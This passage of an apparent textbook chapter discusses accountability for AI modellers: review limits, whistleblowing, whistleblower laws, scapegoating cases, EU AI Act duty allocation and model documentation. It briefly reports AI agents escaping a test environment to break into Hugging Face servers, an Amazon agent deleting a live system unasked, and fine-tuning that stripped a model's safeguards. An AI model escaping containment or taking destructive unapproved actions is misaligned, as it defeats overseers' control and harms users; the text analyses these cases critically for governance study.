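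Holding modellers responsible for work they delegate to a machine is the right starting point, since otherwise they could escape any duty by delegating it. But this rule gives little guidance on how much review is adequate. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 lines of code in an afternoon and a careful person can check 2,000 lines a day. A proper review would take five days. If the employer allows only one day, it has in effect decided that nobody will read 8,000 of the lines, and it should answer for that decision. The modeller is also at fault if they sign for the whole program without disclosing that those lines went unread. A standard of care for this kind of work would have to limit how much one person may approve in a day, much as safety rules limit how long a lorry driver may drive.

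Licensing exams would also need to change, because the ability to write code is becoming a poor guide to whether someone can judge it. Malpractice law has a more basic problem. Courts defer to custom because it reflects the accumulated judgement of competent people, but customs for supervising agents may be only a few months old. If an agent picked the hospital tool's warning setting and the modeller accepted it without looking, the modeller exercised no professional judgement for a court to defer to. A modeller who had compared several settings and recorded why they chose one would have a much better defence, even if an agent had done all the calculations.

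## The individual employee: refusing, reporting and being blamed

Under professional codes, modellers should put the public first, but most modellers have a manager who can overrule them. Suppose the modeller in the hospital case had worked out before the sale that only 14% of warnings would be true on the quiet wards. The modeller tells the product manager, who replies that nobody reads the instructions anyway and that the sale will go ahead. The modeller has no authority to remove the danger.

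### Objecting, refusing, resigning and reporting

*Objecting* inside the company means telling someone with authority about the danger, preferably in writing. It usually hurts the employee less than the other options. It also changes what other people answer for, because a manager who has read the 14% figure can no longer claim not to have known. It is fair to expect this of almost any modeller, since the modeller may be the only person who has seen the problem.

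*Refusing* means declining to do a particular piece of work while keeping the job. A modeller should refuse to delete the figures for quiet wards from a test report, because deleting them would be taking part in a deception. The duty to refuse is much weaker if the modeller merely thinks the company has struck the wrong balance between false alarms and missed patients, since competent people disagree about that balance.

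*Resigning* ends the modeller's part in the project but may leave patients no safer, and it can be very expensive. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

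*Reporting* outside the company, or whistleblowing, means telling a customer, a regulator or the public. It may be the only way to reach someone who can stop the harm. But it usually breaks a promise of confidentiality, and an employee who has misread the evidence can hurt colleagues and a useful product.

How much we can demand of a modeller depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how far their own work contributes to it, and what they stand to lose by acting. An engineer with savings and other job offers can refuse at much less risk than a colleague on a work visa, who might lose the right to stay in the country. The colleague should still object, but it would be harsh to blame them for going no further.

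### When reporting is permitted and when it is required

The philosopher Richard De George set out the best-known conditions in the early 1980s. He was writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. He thought engineers had to tell management about dangers, but that they had no general duty to make management agree. On his account, an employee is *permitted* to report outside the company when three conditions hold:

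1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has told their immediate superior.
3. The superior has done nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other routes inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

The employee is *required* to report when two more conditions hold:

4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
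5. The employee has good reason to think that reporting will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

In the hospital case, the modeller has met the second condition but not the third, because the company may have a safety officer or a director who would take the figures more seriously. If they also refuse to act, the modeller is permitted to report, provided that the harm is serious enough. It probably is if the hospital plans to rely on the tool to catch patients who would otherwise die.

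The evidence is unusually good, because anyone with the company's test results can check the arithmetic in minutes. But it proves only that most warnings will be false, and the modeller would need evidence from other alarms to argue that nurses will stop responding. Whether the fifth condition holds depends on whom the modeller tells. The head of nursing at the second hospital could bring back the cancelled trial with one decision, while newspaper editors might not find the story interesting. So the modeller could have a duty to tell the hospital but not the press.

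The third condition is a problem when harm is imminent. If the hospital will switch the tool on tomorrow, a modeller who follows the procedure by waiting three months for a board meeting fails the patients. It seems better to require only the internal steps that could work in time.

In 1996 the philosopher Michael Davis objected that employees who report wrongdoing seldom prevent the harm, often because it has already happened, and usually suffer for reporting it. If so, De George's fifth condition will rarely hold, and his duty to report will almost never apply. Davis based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that employees must reveal serious wrongdoing when their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

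This account fits modellers, because they make the thing that does the harm. It places a greater duty on the modeller than on a payroll clerk at the same company who happens to see the test results, which seems right. But it places no duty on the clerk, even if one phone call from the clerk would save several lives. De George's conditions deal better with the clerk's case, so both accounts are needed.

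### Google and Project Maven

Employees can also act together, which spreads the risk. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. Most of Google's staff learned about it in early 2018, and more than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war. They feared that the military would use the system to choose targets. About a dozen employees resigned.

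Google said the contract covered only non-offensive uses. The software flagged images for people to review, which Google said would save lives and spare analysts tedious work. Even if that is true, the software could still contribute to a strike, since the analyst who reviews a flagged image may pass it to the person who orders the strike.

In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military work, and that managers had postponed the feature.

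The protest changed what Google did, but the Defense Department continued the project with other contractors. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by then its staff had lost some of their power. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 people over protests against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had all helped disrupt its offices, while the organisers said some had only been watching.

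### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and the third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

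OpenAI said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

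The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with internal policies still "being developed in real time". Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure advanced models can still be monitored, and says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she had asked the IT department to remove that access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

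Twenty Democratic members of Congress wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared and why that justified dismissing them. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at another safety organisation. Such messages could hide a leak, but careful people also use them for ordinary privacy.

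A company whose models can break into computers has good reason to control who sees the models' designs. A researcher can also be right about safety and still mishandle a document. The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear, and OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the rules as they stood in September. If conduct that managers had accepted for months became grounds for dismissal overnight, the researchers had no fair chance to comply. The researchers also say uncertainty about the rules has frightened their former colleagues, which could happen even if OpenAI had a sound reason for each dismissal.

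According to a less disputed part of the same letter, as Constantin reports it, two other OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. By warning them, the two employees did the first thing De George asks. If the account is right, most of the responsibility for continuing without better monitoring passed to the executives.

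### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most to people who report dangers from AI, and one of them is still a proposal.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025; still a proposal in August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks at developers of the most powerful models | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | People who work on AI |
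| What they may report | A danger of catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 itself | A breach of EU law in the areas covered | A substantial and specific danger to the public or national security, or a breach of law |
| Where they may report | Certain people inside the company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Inside the company or to the government |

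**SB 53** sets a high threshold. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report a breach of the act without meeting that threshold, for example if a developer publishes misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law would do nothing for the modeller in the hospital case, whose employer is too small and whose tool endangers one ward at a time. (An older California law protects employees who report suspected illegality at any company.)

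SB 53 would probably not have settled the OpenAI dispute either. The researchers may well have held jobs that the law covers, but METR is not a public authority, and the researchers say they were collaborating with it rather than reporting their employer.

The **EU directive** covers many more people. An employee can go straight to a public authority without telling a manager, so the law allows reporting earlier than De George would. It protects someone who goes to the press only in certain cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an authority has failed to act. The main gap is that the report must concern a breach of law, and the EU has delayed some of the duties that a developer could breach. Medsker and Virmani (2026) say in *The accountability vacuum* that the changes have pushed meaningful enforcement of the AI Act to 2027 or 2028. Until then, a modeller worried about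 a hospital tool may have to rely on EU product safety rules.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would fill that gap in the United States by protecting reports about dangers that are still legal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that American law has used the same test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. Private-sector employees have only a patchwork of laws, most of which cover reports of illegal conduct. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned the government.

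Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress could also weaken existing protections. A bipartisan draft from the same month would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This might override SB 53's protections too, unless lawmakers made an exception.

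Even a broad law helps only if employees can show why they lost their jobs. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The EU directive is even more generous to employees. Once an employee shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that it had another good reason for its actions.

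### The moral crumple zone

An employee can also be blamed for an accident because they were the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

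One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion blamed the pilots. Elish pointed out that years of automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, and that the system handed control back to them when flying was especially difficult.

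In the hospital case, the nurse who ignored the true warning is most likely to fill this role. The hospital's records would show the warning, the time and the nurse's name, but they might not show that six out of seven warnings were false or that a manager had cancelled the trial. Employers usually pay the damages in such cases, so the nurse is more likely to face dismissal or a disciplinary hearing than to have to pay.

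In December 2025, according to Medsker and Virmani, an AI agent at Amazon that was assigned to fix a defect deleted and rebuilt a live system without asking anyone, and customers in mainland China lost a service for 13 hours. Their account relies partly on a blog. Amazon attributed the incident to "user error" because an engineer had broader permissions than they should have. Narrower permissions would have prevented it, so Medsker and Virmani go too far when they argue that Amazon blamed a person for something no human could have prevented. Whether the engineer deserved blame depends on who chose the permissions. Some blame would be fair if the engineer had ignored a rule, but not if the company had set the same permissions for everyone and the engineer just happened to be using the agent that day.

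### Volkswagen's engineers and Uber's safety driver

Individual employees are sometimes to blame when a company's technology does harm. James Liang was one of the engineers behind Volkswagen's emissions software. He and his colleagues had realised that a new diesel engine could not both meet American emissions limits and attract customers, so they designed a way to cheat. Liang pleaded guilty and helped investigators. In 2017 a US judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison, more than prosecutors had asked for. His lawyer blamed his conduct on misguided loyalty to the company.

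Courts punished others besides Liang. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had helped to mislead American regulators, was sentenced to seven years in prison. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them, including a former head of diesel development, to prison. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties. Its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, has denied wrongdoing, and a German court suspended his trial because of his health.

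Rafaela Vasquez did a very different job, as the safety driver in one of Uber's self-driving test cars. On 18 March 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Vasquez was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. US accident investigators found that her phone had distracted her and gave this as the probable cause. Prosecutors said she had been watching a television programme. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it while she checked work messages.

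The investigators also criticised Uber severely. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off when the computer was driving. The company had also reduced the crew from two people to one and done little to check that drivers were paying attention.

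Local prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation.

### What separates accountability from scapegoating

To judge whether it is fair to blame an individual, it helps to ask what they knew, what they had the power to do, and whether their superiors are also held accountable.

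| | What they knew | What they could have done | Whether superiors answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | That the software deceived regulators | Refused or reported it, at the risk of his job | Several managers and the company did |
| Vasquez | That she had to watch the road | Watched it and braked, in conditions that made attention hard to keep up | No manager faced charges |
| The nurse in the hospital case | That most warnings were false | Checked the patient, at the cost of other patients' care | Not if the inquiry stops at the records |

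Liang's punishment is fairly easy to justify. The purpose of his work was to deceive, so he needed no special foresight to see what was wrong with it. Fear for his job makes his choice easier to understand but does not come close to excusing years of fraud.

Vasquez also had some knowledge and some power, so she was not a pure case of Elish's crumple zone. Her job was almost entirely to watch the road. But Uber's managers could have foreseen that her attention would drift, and they had months to improve the arrangements, while she had a few seconds to compensate for flaws in them. Holding her accountable was fair, but it was unfair that hers was the only conviction.

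Unlike the other two, the third question doesn't affect how much blame Vasquez deserves. She would have been no less distracted if Uber's managers had gone to prison. But punishing her alone suggests that one careless employee explains the crash, and a company that believes this will replace the driver and keep the single-person crew.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach, lists as defendants two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 others whom the state has not yet named. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The case could still reach individuals, but it begins with the organisations that decided how to run the tests. An inquiry into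 the Uber crash could also have begun there.

### Answering for work that an AI wrote

Programmers who approve code written by AI may be moving into a position like Vasquez's. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) report on interviews with 21 people at a Danish company whose products include software for public health and taxation. The company had been encouraging its staff to use AI for about a year. All ten software engineers expressed what the researchers call accountability anxiety, as did two of the five senior managers, one of the three testers and none of the three architects.

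One engineer had to make notifications work on two kinds of phone and had "absolutely no idea" how to do part of it. He planned to ask an AI model to analyse the problem and propose solutions. This relieved the stress of working it out himself, but he wondered whether the result would work and whether he could stand behind it. Another read the AI's output line by line because he was accountable for it, and felt he was working harder than before. A third said the work would go much faster if engineers weren't responsible for the code.

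The company did not force anyone to use AI, but it asked staff to rate themselves on a five-level scale that ended with agents doing most of the work, and it wanted them to reach the upper levels. Yet it had no comprehensive policy on AI. One engineer said that if the company wanted people at those levels, it had to provide rules that made this possible. Alami and colleagues argue that by trusting employees without giving them clear rules, the company left each one to act as their own compliance officer.

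The study covers one company with unusually strict standards, and the participants volunteered through the manager who ran the AI programme. The interviewers asked people directly how it felt to be responsible for code they had not written, which may help explain why every engineer expressed some anxiety. An engineer had to make only one such remark to be counted. The study includes no information on how often the code failed or whether the company ever blamed anyone for it.

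The engineers' position is uncomfortable, but they can at least say which parts they don't understand. Some keep more control by limiting what they delegate, and one tester refuses to connect AI tools directly to other systems because he does not want to lose his job over a mistake. Others set aside time to write code by hand, partly so they can still judge what an AI produces.

Employers also have to give engineers what they need to oversee AI agents. Medsker and Virmani argue that people who oversee an agent need to know why it proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse that action. They also need time to consider the proposal and a way to stop the action that the agent cannot bypass. An engineer who has all of these can fairly be held responsible for approving bad code. Without them, the engineer's name will still be on the approval record, but much of the responsibility belongs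 to whoever set up the review.

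## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

An engineer needs enough time and information to review an AI system properly, and other companies often hold some of that information. A law can assign duties to each organisation in the supply chain. The most detailed attempt so far is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Legislators amended it in July 2026, before its rules for the riskiest permitted uses had begun to apply.

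### What the AI Act asks of each organisation

In the act, the developer of an AI system is the *provider*. Most of the act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. These include systems for certain listed purposes, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. The warning tool in the invented hospital case would probably count as a medical device that needs this check, because nurses rely on it to notice patients in danger.

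Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and complete a *conformity assessment*, a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists among the deployer's duties following the developer's instructions, putting competent people in charge of oversight, monitoring the system and suspending its use if a risk appears. In the hospital case, the duties would be divided roughly as follows.

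| Task | The software company | The second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Test the tool's accuracy and risks, and complete the conformity assessment before selling it | No express duty to run its own trial, unless the instructions require one |
| Document | Write a technical file, and instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limits | Keep the tool's automatic records for at least six months |
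| Monitor | Collect and study evidence of how the tool performs after the sale | Watch how it performs on the wards, and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |
| Train staff | Help its own staff to understand AI | Put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight |
| Report | Report serious incidents to the authorities, in this case mainly under medical device rules | Tell the company about a serious incident at once, then the authorities |

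The hospital could cancel its trial without clearly breaking the act. But a deployer has to follow the company's instructions, so the company could have made the trial compulsory by adding one sentence to them: "Test this tool for a month on each type of ward before relying on it." The modeller is probably best placed to suggest that sentence.

The act gives an employed modeller no duties of their own, though a modeller who sells a system independently can be a provider, because the definition covers people as well as companies. The developer of a high-risk system must still set out in writing what its managers and staff are responsible for. A company could use that document to name the modeller who tests the tool and the manager who decides which wards it suits.

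Makers of *general-purpose models*, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate duties because they cannot know every use in advance. Teichmann (2026) explains in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that they must document how they built and tested the model, and give companies that build on it the information they need to meet their own duties. The act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The makers of these models must also assess and reduce that risk.

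### Which rules apply now

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates as amended.

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a general duty to improve staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of the makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement of the rules already in force |
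| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems with listed purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, probably including the hospital tool |

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for listed purposes and in August 2027 for regulated products. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to countries that had not yet set up their enforcement authorities. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management and were still working on the rest.

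If the patient in the hospital case died this winter, neither the company nor the hospital would have breached the duties in the first table that come from the rules on high-risk systems. Medical device law would still apply. So would the duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, but the amendments weakened it. Employers now have to take measures to support that understanding, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

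The delay will have effects after 2028 too. A developer that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This spares companies the cost of certifying old products again, but it also discourages them from improving those products. Suppose a company learns in 2029 that its tool gives too many false warnings on quiet wards. If it significantly redesigns the tool to fix the problem, it takes on the full set of duties. It could still correct the instructions without taking on those duties, because that would not change the design.

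### When a customer becomes the developer

Companies do not always stay in the roles that a law assigns them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the amended text on an official EU website, describes three ways in which another organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the original conformity assessment did not plan for, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its purpose.
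- It takes a system that was not high-risk and gives it a high-risk purpose.

A hospital that asks an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency takes on the duties of a developer, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. A hospital that retrains the warning tool on its own patients may have made a substantial modification. Changing only the warning setting, within a range the company has already assessed, probably does not count as one.

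The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is reasonable if the developer means the ban, but a chatbot company could abuse it by putting the ban in its terms while its sales staff try to sell to hospitals.

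*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, asks where such a ban should appear and whether the developer should back it with technical safeguards. It also describes a hypothetical hospital that has connected several systems from different companies. One system estimates each patient's surgical risk. Another monitors patients after surgery and uses that estimate to set how readily it alerts nurses. The maker of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The original assessment provided for such updates, so this is probably not a substantial modification. But a score of "high risk" now means something slightly different, so the monitoring system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

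Suppose the update moves an 80-year-old from high to medium risk, so the alarm now waits longer before alerting a nurse. Each company can say its own product works as described. Only the hospital necessarily knows that it has connected the two products, so it would be sensible to make the hospital ask for notice of updates and check its alarms after each one. The companies would have to give that notice, but CERRE points out that the act contains little about how companies should tell each other about changes.

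Small updates can also add up. If each monthly update lowered the share of deteriorating patients that a tool detects by half a percentage point, that share would fall from 80% to 74% in a year, although no single update looked important. CERRE suggests that regulators could require a periodic check for this. It also wants most routine updates to be exempt from a new assessment, so that developers are not afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, would all benefit from this exemption. It is still a good idea if the periodic check comes with it.

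### Companies that adapt general-purpose models

Under European Commission guidelines, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses, a company that adapts a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. Retraining the model on a few thousand hospital letters might take 10^19, a 100,000th of the threshold.

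The test is easy to apply, and it protects small companies from duties designed for large ones. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, overcame the safeguards of one of OpenAI's models by retraining it on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Anyone who does this stays far below the threshold. They might still become the provider of a high-risk system if they give the model a high-risk purpose, but no one submits a model for assessment if its purpose is, for instance, fraud.

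Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that rules for the original developer alone may fail, because companies that adapt models can make them more capable or remove their safeguards. But there are many such companies, and regulating them all directly could overwhelm regulators and discourage useful work. Williams and colleagues expect governments will need to make the original developers reduce the risks of later modification. They think direct rules for adapters may also be justified where adapters can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

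This order of priorities seems right for the most dangerous abilities, because a handful of developers can address them before thousands of other companies get the model. It works less well for ordinary harms. For example, the developer of a language model can hardly prevent a company from adapting it badly for one hospital's discharge letters, but the company can test the adapted model on those letters.

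### Four reasons for giving someone a duty

Teichmann names four principles for dividing duties along the chain: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would similarly look at what each organisation contributed to the risk, what it knew, what it controlled and how well it could have prevented the harm. These principles agree in simple cases but can conflict in others.

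*Control* suggests that the software company should answer for the tool's design and the hospital for how nurses use it. Only the hospital can make sure that somebody is free to respond to a warning. (Teichmann also uses control to explain the act's lighter duties for openly released models, whose makers have given up control over later use.)

*Knowledge* leads to duties to tell and to ask, because the company and the hospital each hold a figure that the other needs.

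*Capacity to prevent harm* depends partly on how much work prevention takes. Suppose 200 hospitals buy a tool, and a modeller needs one day to prepare a table of its expected false warnings. The company should prepare the table, because otherwise each hospital would have to spend a day on it. The hospitals should run the trials, because the company cannot find out centrally how the nurses on a particular ward will react.

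*Benefit* is a better guide to who should pay for a precaution than to who should carry it out. If the company earns most of the money from a sale, it could fairly pay for the hospital's trial, even though it would be a poor choice to run the trial on the hospital's ward.

The principles conflict when a company with three employees builds an app for clinics on a large developer's language model. The developer has far more capacity to prevent harm, but the small company chose the app's purpose and knows the clinics. Dividing the work by task helps. The developer can test once, for all its customers, how often the model invents facts, while the small company can test whether the app invents drug doses. If the small company needs special access to do that properly, the developer should have to provide it.

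AI agents make the division harder because, as Reed and colleagues point out, the user sets the goal but the agent works out the means. In the invented case of the clinic that told an agent to shorten its waiting list, the clinic controlled the goal, but the developer knew more about the shortcuts that agents take. The developer could have sold the agent with a default setting that required approval before it removed anyone from the list. The clinic could still have switched off this safeguard, but it would have had to do so deliberately.

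Reed and colleagues would keep primary responsibility with the regulated organisation that uses the AI, such as a bank, and extend the regulator's powers to its suppliers. Keeping the organisation primarily responsible is sensible because a customer or patient needs one obvious place to complain, but it is fair only if the organisation can get the information it needs from its suppliers. Microsoft funded the research, though the conclusion would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

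### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger exercise, in which 272 experts rated how responsible various groups were for addressing each of 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons. The scale ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the *Delphi* method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their minds.

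Developers of general-purpose models received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did for most risks. Users received at most a moderate rating. People affected by AI without necessarily using it mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that holding affected people responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Saeri and colleagues argue that for the most severe harms, anything deployers or users do would come too late or be too small in scale.

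That argument is persuasive for a model that could help someone build a weapon. It doesn't apply to the hospital case, where the harm came from a mismatch between one tool and one set of wards, and the deployer was the last organisation that could have noticed. Somebody else could also be rated 5 alongside developers, because the ratings are not shares of a fixed total.

The ratings are also somewhat hard to interpret, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert who thought developers were able to fix a problem but not obliged to might give the same rating as one who thought the reverse. Still, the study shows that a large group of specialists, many of whom disagree about how severe the risks are, would place the main responsibility on developers and the state. Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will accept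 it voluntarily, because a company that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole burden itself but shares the benefit with everyone.

### Passing knowledge down the chain

Most of these duties depend on what one company tells the next. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card*, a short document that describes what a model is for, what data it learned from, how well it works for different groups of people and how it is known to fail. A *system card*, such as the one OpenAI published for GPT-4, covers a finished system, including the safeguards around the model. Teichmann says a company should read the card for the model it is building on, assess the risks of its own product, and then write instructions for the deployer.

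A card can mislead even if everything on it is true. Suppose the card for the hospital tool gives only the tool's *accuracy*, the share of all patients it classifies correctly. For every 1,000 patients in the first hospital, the tool correctly flags 80 who deteriorate and correctly ignores 810 who do not, so its accuracy is 89%. In the second hospital it correctly flags 16 and correctly ignores 882, for an accuracy of almost 90%. The tool scores slightly higher in the second hospital, even though six out of seven of its warnings there are false. A tool that never gave a warning would score 98% there. The second hospital needed to see the two error rates, how common deterioration was in the company's test, and the table of expected false warnings.

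Studies of real model cards have found that they often contain little of the information deployers most need. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Card writers were most likely to fill in the section on training and much less likely to fill in those on limitations and evaluation. Many of these models are probably hobby projects that no hospital would consider, so the overall figures may understate how well commercial products are documented.

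But large companies also leave a lot out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major developers on how much they disclosed about their most important models and the effects of those models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, perhaps partly because the questions changed and new companies were added. Both studies measured whether developers disclosed information, which is easier to check than whether the information was true or whether any customer read it.

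Better cards would solve only part of the problem. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation may not know about a risk in the AI it uses. The supplier may keep the risk secret for commercial reasons or not know about it, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products interact. A duty to publish a card helps with secrecy. A duty to test is needed for risks the supplier does not know about. Only monitoring after installation is likely to reveal problems between connected systems, as in CERRE's hospital example.

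### How banks manage their models

Banks have long used models to judge loans, set prices and estimate possible losses, and their regulators have had time to work out who should check them. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The arrangement it describes has four main parts:

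- A developer builds the model and documents its assumptions and limits.
- An independent validator, with no stake in the model's approval, checks the theory behind it, tests its results and goes on reviewing it in use.
- An owner in the part of the bank that uses the model is responsible for using it properly.
- An inventory lists every model in the bank, with its purpose and any restrictions on its use.

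Here the developer is usually a team inside the bank. A bank that buys a model from a supplier is expected to validate it too, and to ask the supplier for test results. The guidance calls the validator's job "effective challenge" and says it depends on the right incentives, enough expertise, and enough influence to get the model changed.

Similar principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each bank should have a senior manager with overall responsibility for the arrangements, so that the regulator knows whom to contact.

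The second hospital could copy this fairly easily. The head of nursing could own the warning tool, and a statistician from outside the ward could validate it. The inventory would record the tool's version and setting, the wards that use it and the date of the last check. Anyone who wanted to cancel the trial would then have had to ask the validator to approve an untested tool in writing. Ten small hospitals without statisticians of their own could share one.

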